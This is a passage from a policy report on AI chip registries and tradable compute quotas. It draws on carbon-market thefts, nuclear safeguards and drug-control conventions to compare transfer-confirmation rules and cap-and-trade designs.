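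false records, one side = 0.01, or 1 in 100

false records, both sides = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Suppose also that each side fails to respond in time to 2% of valid transfers:

stalled transfers, both sides = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396, or about 4%

The earlier estimate of 4,040 applications a year makes these rates easier to picture.

| Rule | False records a year | Valid transfers stalled a year |
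|---|---|---|
| One side confirms | 40 | 81 |
| Both confirm independently | 0.4 | 160 |
| Both confirm, but 10% of pairs have one owner who answers for both | 4.4 | 152 |

The third row shows how fragile the improvement is. If the same person controls the sender and the receiver, the second confirmation adds nothing, and the error rate for that pair goes back to 1 in 100. If only a tenth of pairs are like this, false records become 11 times as common overall. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that approvals under common control belong to one "trust domain" and should count as one. A registry that knows the beneficial owners can apply this by checking whether the two companies share an owner before relying on their confirmations.

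The harm is similar if half of all receivers copy the sender's figures, with an error rate of about 1 in 200. This is a good reason to have the receiver scan the chips before seeing the sender's list.

Requiring both confirmations also stalls about two extra valid transfers for each false record it prevents. Adding an approver that also missed its deadline 2% of the time would raise the stalled share to 5.9%, or 238 transfers a year. If capital costs 10% a year, each week's delay to the $312 million Malaysian consignment costs about $600,000. But most stalls should end with a reminder or a phone call, whereas a false record can go unnoticed for years. The extra delay seems worth accepting for a consignment of this size, but clearly not for a single chip sold to a hobbyist.

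### When a party cannot sign, or need not

The following exceptions are mostly original analysis, since published proposals cover only a few of them.

If a company becomes insolvent, its managers may no longer have authority to sell its chips. The court-appointed administrator should then confirm the transfer in their place. A lender that takes the chips as repayment may have no quota. The registry could record the lender as the owner but require the chips to stay where they are, switched off, until the lender finds a buyer with enough unused quota.

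When an agency seizes smuggled chips, the sender is unwilling, so a court order should replace the smuggler's confirmation. The agency should still confirm the chips' serial numbers. A government might seize chips to use them outside its quota, so seized chips could go into a separate custody account and stay switched off. The draft by Scher and colleagues already calls for inspectors or other approved methods to continually verify that chips are off where nobody can verify their use, and the same checks would work for seized chips.

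In an emergency, the draft lets chips move before anyone approves the transfer, and the confirmations could also come later. The receiving data centre would file its count when the chips arrive, and the sender would confirm within two days. If the chips take the receiver over its quota, the registry would record a temporary excess with an end date. By that date, the chips would have to go back or pass through the full procedure, so the parties would gain only a few weeks by faking an emergency.

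Moves within one company need a record, but a second signature adds nothing. The draft rule from CNAS covers relocations between a company's own buildings and treats transfers between affiliated companies as changes of ownership. A merger may also count as a change of ownership if it gives a new entity control of the chips. The previous owner may no longer exist after a merger, so requiring it to report the change could be awkward. For all these moves, the registry should ask for one confirmation from the company and some outside evidence from the new site, such as an inspector's count. A move across a border still needs an approver.

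Small purchases hardly justify two confirmations. CNAS would require a report only for more than 100 items over any three-month period. But the export category named in the draft covers computers as well as the boards inside them, so one item can be a server with eight accelerators. A reseller could move 100 servers containing 800 chips every three months without filing a report. A threshold in H100-equivalents would avoid this problem.

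When a large AI developer buys a chip that OHGOOD has stopped tracking, the developer alone would record the purchase, because it has more resources than the small owner and understands the register better.

### Which rule for which transfer

A reasonable principle is to require a party to confirm any entry that would take something from it or impose a duty on it. An approver is necessary where the transfer could harm someone outside the deal, or where the two parties may be working together. The following rules apply this to the main kinds of transfer and are again original analysis.

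| Transfer | Who confirms | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Large sale across a border | Both companies | Yes, with the receiving state's consent where a treaty or its own law requires it |
| Large sale between unrelated companies in one country | Both companies | Automatic check of headroom and ownership, with some cases going to an official |
| Sale of quota without chips | Both companies, after a waiting period | Automatic check |
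| Move within one company | The company, with evidence from the new site | Only across a border or where a limit applies to each site |
| Rental | The customer once, then the provider for each rental | Only above a set volume |
| Small retail sale | The seller | No |
| Large developer buying from a small owner | The buyer | No, unless the purchases add up to a large number |

For rentals, the customer would confirm only once, by giving its cloud provider permission to write to its account, as OHGOOD allows. The customer should still be able to see and dispute the entries, since the provider could otherwise record computing use that the customer never ordered.

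Large domestic sales are the hardest case to decide. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require international approval even for these. That could be justified under a treaty between rivals, because a state and its companies might agree to hide chips. In a national registry, the two companies' confirmations and an automatic check should be enough for most sales. Officials could then concentrate on buyers with new accounts, unclear owners or unusually large orders, where the two confirmations are least likely to be independent.

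## What happened in other fields when one or both sides had to authorise?

Chip registries exist only as proposals, so evidence on who should confirm a transfer has to come from things governments already track. In the EU's carbon market, the sender alone authorises a transfer. The Paris Agreement and the UN's 1961 drug convention require the consent of two states. For nuclear material, both states report the transfer to an international agency, which does not have to approve it.

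### Carbon allowances in the EU

Since 2005 the EU's emissions trading system has required power stations and factories, and later airlines, to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Allowances exist only as entries in a registry, and companies can sell any they do not need. Until 2012 each country ran its own registry. A central log recorded every transaction and automatically checked it for irregularities, but these checks did little to stop a thief who had a valid password.

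The first thefts, in January 2010, took little skill. Criminals sent account holders a bogus email asking for their login details, and a handful in Germany replied. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, reported that the German registry had lost about 250,000 allowances and that the attacks had cost a total of about €3 million. One victim was Armstrong, a German subsidiary of a flooring manufacturer. Its 21,000 stolen allowances went to the British account of Winnington Networks, according to Morris's judgment in the English case *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd*.

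The cement maker Holcim lost far more on 16 November 2010. One million allowances went from its Romanian account to Italy and another 600,000 to Liechtenstein, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 7 April 2016* (2016), which rejected Holcim's claim for compensation. Carbon Pulse's *Holcim launches appeal with EU’s top court over 2010 EUA thefts* reports that within hours the allowances had passed through four more countries on their way to exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam. Authorities eventually returned around 695,000. When it sued, Holcim valued the allowances still missing at about €15 million.

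Holcim asked the European Commission to freeze the stolen allowances. The Commission replied on 14 December that it had no power to do so, and that halting all transfers until the registries had bank-level security would be disproportionate and lack a legal basis. It halted transfers five weeks later, after three more attacks, but companies could still hand in allowances to cover their emissions, and futures trading continued. The Commission's best estimate, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2011), was that thieves had taken roughly 2 million allowances, less than 0.02% of those in circulation.

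Sartor (2011), in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS*, blames uneven enforcement of security rules for the thefts from national registries. The EU had approved minimum security rules in 2010, but by late January 2011 only half of the 27 member states' registries had implemented them. The registries that thieves had just robbed had apparently not done so.

The European Commission then added several protections, set out in its *Questions & Answers On Emissions Trading* (2011), and merged the national registries into one. The table shows the main rules in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019) as they stood at the end of 2023.

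| Rule | How it works | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | One representative of the sender starts a transfer, and another approves it through a separate channel | The sender, if a thief has only one person's login |
| Trusted account list | Two representatives of the sender add a recipient, and the addition takes effect on the fourth working day | The sender, against quick transfers to strangers |
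| Delayed execution | A transfer to an account that is not on the list waits until noon on the next working day, or the one after | The sender, who can cancel up to two hours before |
| Good-faith purchase | An honest buyer keeps the allowances even if somebody stole them earlier | The receiver and later buyers |

If a thief orders a transfer just before noon on Monday, the sender has about 22 hours to cancel it, compared with almost 46 if the order is made just after noon. The delay helps only if somebody at the company reads the registry's notifications. Many industrial accounts have more protection because they can send allowances only to trusted accounts unless the holder applies for an exemption, according to *Trusted accounts*, user guidance from the Swedish energy agency, Energimyndigheten.

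The rules on approving and executing transfers do not require the receiver to accept. This does little harm with allowances, because they are an asset and a company loses nothing by receiving some uninvited. An acceptance step would not have done much against the thefts either. Winnington, for example, would presumably have accepted Armstrong's allowances. The English court held Winnington liable because it had "willfully and recklessly" failed to make the inquiries an honest and reasonable person would make, according to New Law Journal's *Armstrong DLW GmbH v Winnington Networks Ltd* (2012).

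A receiver's confirmation would be more useful against honest mistakes. Under the EU rules, a company can ask to reverse a transaction in which it handed in or deleted allowances by mistake, but not an ordinary transfer to another company. If it sends allowances to the wrong trusted account, it has to ask for them back or go to court.

Requiring a second approver has weaknesses too. An account's two representatives must be different people, but the same person may represent several accounts. A national administrator may also start or approve a transfer for a representative who is locked out. Both rules are convenient for honest companies, but in a chip registry they could make two confirmations less independent than they look.

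The Commission also hid each allowance's serial number from everyone except registry administrators, who can give it to the authorities. In early 2011, lists of stolen allowances had circulated among traders, who became nervous about buying any allowances because some countries' courts might order a buyer to return stolen ones. Sartor reports a suggestion that the Commission instead publish an official list of stolen allowances so that traders could avoid them. Completed transfers also became final because undoing them could disrupt the whole market, as the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1193/2011* (2011) explains. A victim can still sue for the same number of allowances, but not for particular ones.

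In by far the largest fraud in the carbon market, traders bought allowances from abroad free of value-added tax, resold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared without paying it to the government. Carbon Pulse puts the lost revenue at over €5 billion. The fraud did not depend on stolen passwords, and both sides had agreed to the sales, so a second confirmation would not have stopped them. The EU responded by asking member states to make the buyer pay the tax instead of the seller.

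In 2010 some carbon credits also returned to the market after companies had used them. A Hungarian company had handed in the credits, Hungary's government had legally resold them, and they reached companies that could not use them again. The EU now puts used credits in a retirement account from which nobody can sell them. A chip registry needs the same protection for the entries of chips that owners report as destroyed. Otherwise, someone could use a closed entry to cover a working chip.

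The European Court of Auditors' *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015) found a marked fall in reported incidents, but still called for tighter checks on new accounts and better monitoring of transactions. The EU introduced many measures at about the same time, so the fall is little evidence of the effect of any one of them.

### Emission cuts traded between states

Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement of 2015, one country can pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own climate target. The transfer covers only the right to count those cuts. Both states must authorise this use, so two companies cannot arrange it on their own.

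Each state keeps its own emissions account, and the two make matching changes known as corresponding adjustments. The seller adds the tonnes it has sold to its emissions, and the buyer subtracts them. Suppose that the seller emits 100 million tonnes, the buyer emits 60 million, and they trade 5 million:

with both adjustments: (100 + 5) + (60 − 5) = 160 million tonnes

with only the buyer's: 100 + (60 − 5) = 155 million tonnes

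In the second case, 5 million tonnes of real emissions are missing from the accounts, because both states have claimed the same cut.

The detailed rules, which governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021, require annual data on transfers and fuller reports every two years. The UN climate secretariat checks whether the two states' entries agree, but because states report only periodically, it may find a mismatch long after the buyer has paid. Buyers also worried that a seller might withdraw its authorisation after a sale. In Baku in November 2024, governments agreed that a withdrawal would not normally affect emissions cuts already transferred, unless the states had provided for it in advance.

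The system had produced little evidence by then. The first transfer towards a national climate target, from an electric-bus programme in Thailand to Switzerland around the start of 2024, covered only 1,916 tonnes of emission reductions. Governments plan to review the rules in 2028. They took nine years after the Paris Agreement to settle most of the details, which suggests that states negotiating a treaty on compute quotas should not leave the accounting rules until later.

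EU member states have a simpler way to trade a different emissions unit among themselves. They all have accounts in the Union Registry, which transfers units at the selling state's request and blocks the transfer if the state is selling too much. Between 2026 and 2030, a state can sell up to 10% of a year's allocation in advance. Once the registry has calculated the state's balance for that year, the state can sell only what is left over. Both accounts are in one system, so there is no second report to wait for. A shared quota ledger would have the same advantage.

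### Nuclear material

Governments license nuclear exports under their own laws. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the uranium and plutonium that states declare, receives reports from both the exporting and importing states but does not approve shipments under its agreements with them.

Under the IAEA's standard agreement of 1972, a state exporting more than a certain amount of nuclear material must notify the IAEA after the parties have signed the contract, and normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The importing state must notify the IAEA by the time it takes responsibility for the material. The two states choose when responsibility passes, but it must pass by the time the material arrives, so one of them is responsible throughout the journey. Each state then reports the change in its stock within 30 days of the end of the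 month in which the change occurred.

The receiving plant also takes its own measurement of the material. The agreement calls any gap between this and the sender's figure a "shipper/receiver difference" and requires states to have procedures for reviewing such differences. If the sender records 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 99.8, the 0.2 kilograms may only reflect the limits of the scales. But if ten shipments in a row arrive 0.2 kilograms short, either an instrument has a bias or someone is removing a little each time.

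The IAEA tries to match each export report with an import report. A report may go unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a late form or two names for the same batch. States' reports are confidential, so outsiders know little about how often reports go unmatched or how long these cases take to resolve.

In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds from China, but it did not acknowledge this to the IAEA until 2003. Matching reports had not exposed the shipment in those 12 years. Iran argued that it had been too small to report. The agreement measures shipments in "effective kilograms", which give uranium of low enrichment very little weight. The compounds contained about 1,300 kilograms of uranium:

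1,300 × 0.0001 = 0.13 effective kilograms

The amount of nuclear material was well below the threshold of one effective kilogram for advance notice, but the IAEA replied that Iran still had to report the material as part of its stock. A similar dispute could arise over chips if a treaty required advance notice only for large transfers but registration for smaller ones. The treaty would have to state clearly that small transfers are exempt only from the notice.

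Matching also cannot find a transfer that neither side reports. Baker explains that inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret nuclear sites. After inspectors failed to uncover Iraq's weapons programme, governments strengthened the system with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more access and requires states to report exports of certain nuclear equipment. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the exporter's report.

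Baker finds that this stronger system has had no known major failures. That is encouraging, although the record would not include undetected violations. The record is also evidence for inspections, intelligence and paired reports used together, and the reports alone might do much worse. For AI, Baker advises starting with an incomplete system whose authority and methods can expand quickly when governments are ready.

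### Narcotic drugs

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both states to give 30 days' notice before a transfer of the most dangerous chemicals. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which covers medical opioids such as morphine, is a closer comparison for chip licensing because it requires permission from both states and limits the total amount a country may import.

The two governments have to act in a fixed order. If the convention applied to the 10,000 H100s going to Malaysia, the procedure would be as follows:

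1. Malaysia's government issues a certificate approving the import.
2. The American exporter submits the certificate with its application for an export authorisation.
3. The US government issues the authorisation, which names both companies, states the quantity and the period allowed for shipment, and cites the Malaysian certificate.
4. One copy travels with the chips, and the US government sends another to Malaysia's government.
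5. Malaysia's government returns the authorisation with the quantity that actually arrived, such as 9,940.

The fifth step gives the exporting government an official figure for each delivery, which US chip licences do not automatically provide. The order of the steps also stops exporters from shipping drugs before the importing government has approved them. A similar rule could have prevented the reported build-up of H200s in Hong Kong, because Washington would have needed China's import approval before licensing each sale.

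The convention's quotas depend on estimates of how much of each drug a country will need in a year. Other countries may not knowingly allow exports to that country that exceed the estimated total. Governments send trade figures every quarter to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which supervises the system. If a country has received too much, the INCB can notify the other governments, which must then stop authorising exports to it for the rest of the year, with exceptions for cases such as urgent medical need.

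With only quarterly figures to go on, two exporters can approve shipments that together exceed a country's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 100 kilograms and the country has already imported 60. Exporters in France and India could each see room for 40 and ship that amount, taking the total to 140. The importing government should prevent this, since both exporters need its certificate, but it may be careless or corrupt. A chip registry that counted pending transfers against a country's quota would not have to rely on that government's own tally.

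Traffickers have tried to get around the system with forged import certificates. The INCB therefore urges exporting governments to confirm doubtful certificates with the country that supposedly issued them. In 2015 it launched an online system in which governments can exchange authorisations directly and check them against the importing country's estimate. Using it is voluntary, and paper certificates remain valid. The forgeries are a good reason for a chip registry to get consent directly from the receiver's account and never to accept a document the sender supplies.

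The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances requires both import and export authorisations for the most tightly controlled drugs. For a less strictly controlled group, an exporter only has to send its government a declaration within 90 days of shipment. The UN's Economic and Social Council later asked governments to require both authorisations for this group too, because traffickers were diverting the drugs from legal trade. This suggests that paired authorisation works better than a late notice from the exporter, although the groups also differ in their supply and their appeal to traffickers.

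Paired authorisation does little to control what happens after delivery. During the American opioid crisis, doctors and pharmacies supplied enormous quantities of legally made drugs domestically. Similarly, a perfect record of 10,000 chips entering Malaysia would not show who used them a year later.

### What carries over to AI chips

AI chips have something in common with each of these goods, but no single regime would suit them.

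| What moves | Useful outside the official record? | Usable from another country? | Loses value quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon allowance or credit | No | Only through the accounts | No |
| Uranium or plutonium | Yes | No | No |
| Narcotic drug | Yes | No | Mainly as it nears expiry |
| AI chip | Yes | Yes, over a network | Yes |

Compute quotas resemble carbon allowances, so the EU's protections suit a quota ledger well. The seller needs a second approver and a delay before a large transfer to a new recipient. The buyer's confirmation is less important, because unused quota is an asset and receiving more harms nobody. Confirmation would mainly catch transfers sent to the wrong account. A registry that had to choose between the two should keep the delay rather than the buyer's confirmation.

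Transfers of the chips themselves need rules closer to those for drugs and nuclear material. The receiver would consent before shipment, as with drugs, and do its own count on arrival, as with nuclear material. Counting is easier with chips because two honest counts of 10,000 chips should agree exactly, whereas honest measurements of plutonium can differ slightly.

Hiding serial numbers, as the EU does for emissions allowances, would be a mistake for chips. A stolen allowance can never leave the registry system and still covers one tonne of emissions, so protecting honest buyers does not affect the cap. A stolen chip, however, can run in an unregistered data centre, so anyone thinking of buying a used chip should be able to check whether its serial number is on a list of missing chips. The law might let an honest buyer keep its claim to the chip or to compensation, but that claim should not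 include permission to use the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could make diverted chips legitimate by selling them once to an unsuspecting company.

Remedies also have to be faster. Almost five and a half years passed between the theft from Holcim and the EU court's final judgment. If a chip loses a third of its value each year (an illustrative rate), it would be worth about 11% of its original price by then. A registry would need the power to freeze an entry within hours, which the Commission told Holcim it did not have. The dispute over ownership could be settled afterwards. Advance notice need not slow deliveries much if the process starts once the parties have signed a contract, as in nuclear practice, because the approver can then work while the factory is still making the chips.

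Remote use is the hardest difference to deal with. Morphine and uranium have to be physically present where they are used, so controls on them can concentrate on where they are and who has them. But the Malaysian firm could receive all 10,000 chips with both governments' consent, match every serial number, and rent the whole cluster to a customer in China the next day. Article 6 offers a partial model, because states authorise both the transfer of an emission cut and the purpose for which the buyer will use it. A chip authorisation could similarly name the permitted uses and classes of customer, and require a new decision before they change. However, a buyer can use an emission cut only by entering it in accounts that others review, whereas a chip rental appears in no such accounts unless the provider reports it.

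## Should holders be free to trade compute quotas?

A company can sell unused quota without moving any chips. Trading quotas under a fixed total is called cap-and-trade, as in the EU's carbon market. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of the risks of language models, describes cap-and-trade for computation as an idea that people have "floated" and still needs pilots. By December 2026, no public evidence had emerged of a working market in legal compute limits.

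### How a cap works when no hardware moves

Suppose a regulator caps large training runs at 100 units of computation a year, where one unit is 10^25 FLOP, and issues 100 permits to three developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Permits bought or sold | −8 | 0 | +8 |
| Units of computation used | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| Permits surrendered | 30 | 35 | 33 |
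| Permits banked for later years | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At the end of the year, each developer surrenders one permit for every unit it has used, and the registry cancels those permits. Developer A keeps its two spare permits for a later year. Developer C is three short, so the regulator fines it and issues it three fewer permits next year. Without that deduction, the fine would have to be higher than the price of a permit. If a permit cost $10 million and the only penalty were a $6 million fine for each missing permit, Developer C would save $4 million per missing permit by breaking the limit. The regulator also needs a reliable measurement of each developer's use, which is harder to get when the developer rents its chips.

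A quota on chips held is simpler, because the holder only needs enough quota for as long as it has the chips and doesn't have to surrender any.

The regulator can auction the first permits or give them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two ways of giving them away. Under grandfathering, each company receives permits for a fraction of its past use, so at 90% a developer that used 50 units would get 45 permits and a newcomer would get none. Under benchmarking, the number also depends on how efficient a company ought to be. Auctions apply the same rules to newcomers and incumbents, though incumbents usually have more money.

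### Bornstein and Bedi's allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi want to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete with the largest AI developers. Their cap covers only inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it, because they think a cap on all computation would harm research. Inference is also a large source of revenue and emissions. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 10^27 FLOP a year on it.

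Each company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

A = O × B × C

O is the computation the company uses, which the regulator could average over two years. B is the benchmark, the energy that each operation should take. (Bornstein and Bedi write watts per FLOP, although a yearly allowance strictly needs a unit of energy.) C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the regulator can raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish misconduct. If the company's own energy use per operation is E, its allowances cover this much computation:

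F = A ÷ E

For example, a company that uses 100 units of computation, with B and C both equal to 1, gets 100 allowances. If it needs 0.8 units of energy per unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. If it needs 1.25, it has to buy 25.

Despite its name, this formula does not cap total computation. If every company doubled its use and the benchmark stayed the same, the regulator would issue twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and reduce computation. But when a company exactly meets the benchmark and C is 1, F equals O, so the company can repeat its past use no matter how low the benchmark falls.

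Their main result concerns a single company deciding how much computation, x, to use in a year. Without a cap, it maximises:

u = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the loss from poor performance, which shrinks as the company uses more computation, at a rate that depends on k. The second is the cost of computation, at a per unit. The best level of use is:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

Under the cap, the company can also sell an amount y at a price b, or buy if y is negative, as long as x + y is no more than F. The best level of use becomes:

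x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

A company's best level of compute use is always lower when it can sell its allowances, because every unit it uses is one it cannot sell. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, the best level falls from 10 units to 5. The company's initial allocation, F, does not affect this level. A company with allowances for 8 units uses 5 and sells 3, while one with allowances for 4 uses 5 and buys 1. The allocation changes how much money each company ends up with, but not how much computation it performs.

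The proof assumes one company, one year, a fixed allowance price and no banking. In a real market the price would depend on how many allowances the regulator issued. If every company were identical and had allowances for 8 units, at a price of 0.03 all would want to sell 3 and none would want to buy. The price would have to fall to about 0.0056, at which point each would use all 8. With allowances for 10 units or more, the price would be zero and nobody would use less than before. Similarly, the EU issued too many carbon permits early on and their price crashed, as Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article.

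A second problem appears over several years. Because allowances depend on past use, a company that uses more now gets more later. If each extra unit used this year brings an extra unit of allowances next year, worth 95% as much in today's money, using an allowance really costs only 5% of its price. The company in the example would then cut its use from 10 units to about 9.3, rather than to 5.

The formula also gives only a temporary reward for the kind of efficiency that Bornstein and Bedi most admire. They praise the Chinese developer DeepSeek for designing models that need less computation, partly in response to US export controls. Under their scheme, a company that did this could sell its spare allowances for a while, but its lower use would then reduce its allocation. A company that bought newer chips, which use less energy per operation, would not lose allowances in this way. Since large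 companies can afford the newest chips, they might sell allowances to the start-ups that the scheme is meant to help.

Bornstein and Bedi's revised version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is titled *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*. The title no longer mentions cap-and-trade, but the abstract still proposes it and claims that the system "provably reduces computations". That is true in the model whenever allowances have a positive price, but it does not show that a whole industry would use less computation under the proposed allocation formula.

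### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, is more concerned with safety and would cap training instead. A regulator would use the amount of computation and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would limit the total computation for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, and the number would depend on a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluations. A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the limit.

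Christoph gives no figures for the multiplier, so take 1.0 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a riskier one:

computation covered = permits ÷ risk weight

If the careful developer sells 10 permits to the riskier one, those permits cover 10 ÷ 1.5, or about 6.7 units of computation, instead of 10. If the riskier developer sells 10 permits to the careful one, the amount they cover rises from about 6.7 units to 10. The cap therefore fixes total risk-weighted computation, but the actual amount of computation depends on who holds the permits.

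The weights also influence who buys. If a unit of computation is worth $15 million to both developers, a permit is worth $15 million to the careful developer but only $10 million to the riskier one. The riskier developer will outbid the careful one only if it expects to earn more than 1.5 times as much from each unit. This disadvantage gives it a financial reason to improve its safeguards.

A registry that checked only balances would record that 10 permits had moved from the seller to the buyer, and might let the buyer start a 10-unit run for which this buyer needs 15 permits. The registry therefore has to check the buyer's current weight and who controls the buyer. Otherwise, a developer with a weight of 1.5 could set up a subsidiary with clean paperwork and a weight of 1.0, and train its model there.

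The weight can also change after the sale. Before training, evaluators can examine a developer's safeguards and earlier models, but not the new model, which does not exist yet. If they later raise its weight from 1.0 to 1.5, a developer that has finished a 10-unit run owes 5 more permits. One solution would be to make developers set aside permits at the highest plausible weight and return the surplus after the evaluation.

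Christoph acknowledges that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring for surveillance. He compares the scheme to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans, which banks game in similar ways. The comparison also suggests that developers would work hard to get a low weight, so the evaluators should not depend on them for fees.

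### Efficiency and concentration

The main argument for trade is that a regulator does not know which developer will make the best use of a permit. If one more unit of computation would earn Developer A $5 million and Developer C $20 million, both gain if A sells C a permit for that unit at $10 million, and total computation stays within the cap. Christoph adds that trade helps developers find the cheapest way to comply, and that a market can adapt as technology changes, while detailed rules go out of date.

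The argument for free trading suits carbon dioxide better than computation. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a regulator can ignore who holds the permits. Computation can become more dangerous when one developer has a lot of it. If ten developers have 10 permits each and a risk weight of 1.0, none of them can train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If one developer buys the other 90 permits, it can train a model with 10^27 FLOP, even though the total number of permits has not changed.

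A separate limit on each training run would prevent this. The website Keep the Future Human argues for hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible, including one on the computation that goes into any single neural network. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above a fixed size. Holders could still trade permits under such a limit, as long as nobody could use them to exceed it.

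Concentrating compute in one developer makes inspection easier than spreading it across ten, but that developer may become powerful enough to resist the inspectors. Bornstein and Bedi ask who could restrain a few companies if only they could build human-level AI. Sastry and colleagues also list concentration of power among the dangers of badly designed compute governance, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*.

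### Hoarding and market power

Belfield notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A permit market with so few participants would have little trading, and one large holder could move the price or refuse to sell.

An established developer could also buy permits just to keep them from a competitor. Suppose it would earn $10 billion if it were the only one to train a new model, but it and a newcomer would earn $4 billion each if both did. The newcomer would pay up to $4 billion for the permits it needs. The established developer would pay up to $6 billion to stop it, even if it never used them. The permits would go to the highest bidder, but there would be one fewer model and less competition.

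Bornstein and Bedi's only tool against this is to lower the assistance factor of companies that take "monopolistic actions". That would take effect only at the next allocation, when the newcomer might already be out of business. A limit on holdings would act sooner. It would have to cover everything a beneficial owner controls, including options to buy permits later, and it could not be too low. With three developers and a limit of 30% each, no one could lawfully hold 10 of the 100 permits.

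Banking lets holders keep unused permits for later years, which makes hoarding easier. It also allows a surge in use. If 100 permits are issued each year and developers save 20 of them for three years running, they can use 160 in the fourth. A surge matters less for carbon dioxide because the gas accumulates over decades. AI permits also become more powerful while they are saved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a permit saved for two years could support as much capability as nine could have when it was issued. A regulator that wanted to limit capability could let permits expire after a year, or cancel two-thirds of those a developer carries over each year.

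### Sales between rival states

Under a treaty, states care about their rivals' share as well as the total. Suppose the United States and China may each hold 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and a third country 500,000. If the third country sells 200,000 of its quota to an American company, the world total stays at 2,500,000, but the United States may then hold 20% more than China. Requiring consent from the buying and selling states, as the Paris Agreement does, would not solve this, because China is not part of the deal. The treaty would need either a cap on each country's holdings that trade could not raise or an approval process in which China had a say.

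The selling country might also take the money for several years' quota, withdraw from the treaty and build up its own stock of chips anyway. Allowing countries to sell only the current year's quota would limit the damage.

A cap in only one country causes a different problem, which Bornstein and Bedi call AI leakage. Companies may move abroad to avoid paying for allowances, so Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away. They also discuss the national-security objection that any restraint could help a rival without a cap get ahead. Free allowances do not fully answer that objection.

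Trade could still benefit poorer countries. Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for auditors, evaluations and other public goods where they are lacking. A government that sold its quota every year would also have an income, but it would leave its own companies little room to grow.

### A permit without chips

A permit allows its holder to compute but does not supply the computing power. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A permit buyer that cannot get those chips, perhaps because BIS has refused its supplier a licence, can use the permit only by renting computing power.

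The same applies to the whole market. If the cap is 100 units and the world's chips can perform only 80, at least 20 permits are surplus and the price should be close to zero. If the chips can perform 120, permits are scarce and have a price. Tight export controls or a shortage of chips could therefore make a permit market pointless for years.

A buyer without chips might still want permits to resell, to block a competitor or to prepare for a future delivery. An approver could deter speculators by demanding proof that the buyer has access to chips, but a start-up may need the permit before anyone will lend it money for the chips. It would be fairer to give the start-up a fixed period, such as six months, to show a chip order or a rental contract.

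### Markets that rent out computing time

Companies already trade computing power. GARP's *Can't Get Enough Compute* (2026) names Silicon Data and Ornn as operators of marketplaces for graphics processors. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs several large US exchanges, announced futures linked to the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract represents a month's rent. An AI developer could use them to protect itself against rising rents.

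The planned launch on 5 October did not go ahead. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had received more than 100 responses to its request for public comments. The CFTC was extending its review by at least 60 days, so trading could not start before early 2027, according to *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) that cites the Financial Times. Reports differ on whether a similar product is already available. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi offered one, but 聯合新聞網 describes Kalshi's product as planned.

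None of these contracts changes how much computation the law allows anyone to perform. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for a month would still need permits under a cap on use, and someone who buys a future is only hedging against a change in price or betting on one. The CFTC fears manipulation because rental prices are opaque and a few suppliers control the market. That concern is also relevant to permits, because a market in permits for frontier training could have even fewer participants.

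### Free trade, notice or approval

| Rule | When a sale takes effect | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | As soon as software has checked both accounts | Selling the same permit twice; breaches of fixed limits | Nobody looks at unusual deals before the buyer uses the permits |
| Trade with notice | After a waiting period, unless a court or regulator uses some other power to stop it | Some fraud and some hoarding | The regulator may see a harmful deal coming and have no power to block it |
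| Trade with approval | When an approver agrees | Harmful concentration and sales that upset a treaty | Delay, and refusals for political reasons |

Even free trade needs the automatic check of the buyer's weight, owner and total holdings. For small domestic sales, that check and the short delay used for carbon allowances should be enough. Notice suits larger domestic sales because it lets competitors and regulators see who is building up a large holding. Approval makes sense when a sale would take the buyer above a set share of all permits or move quota between rival states. As with chip transfers, the approver should have a deadline and a published list of grounds for refusal.

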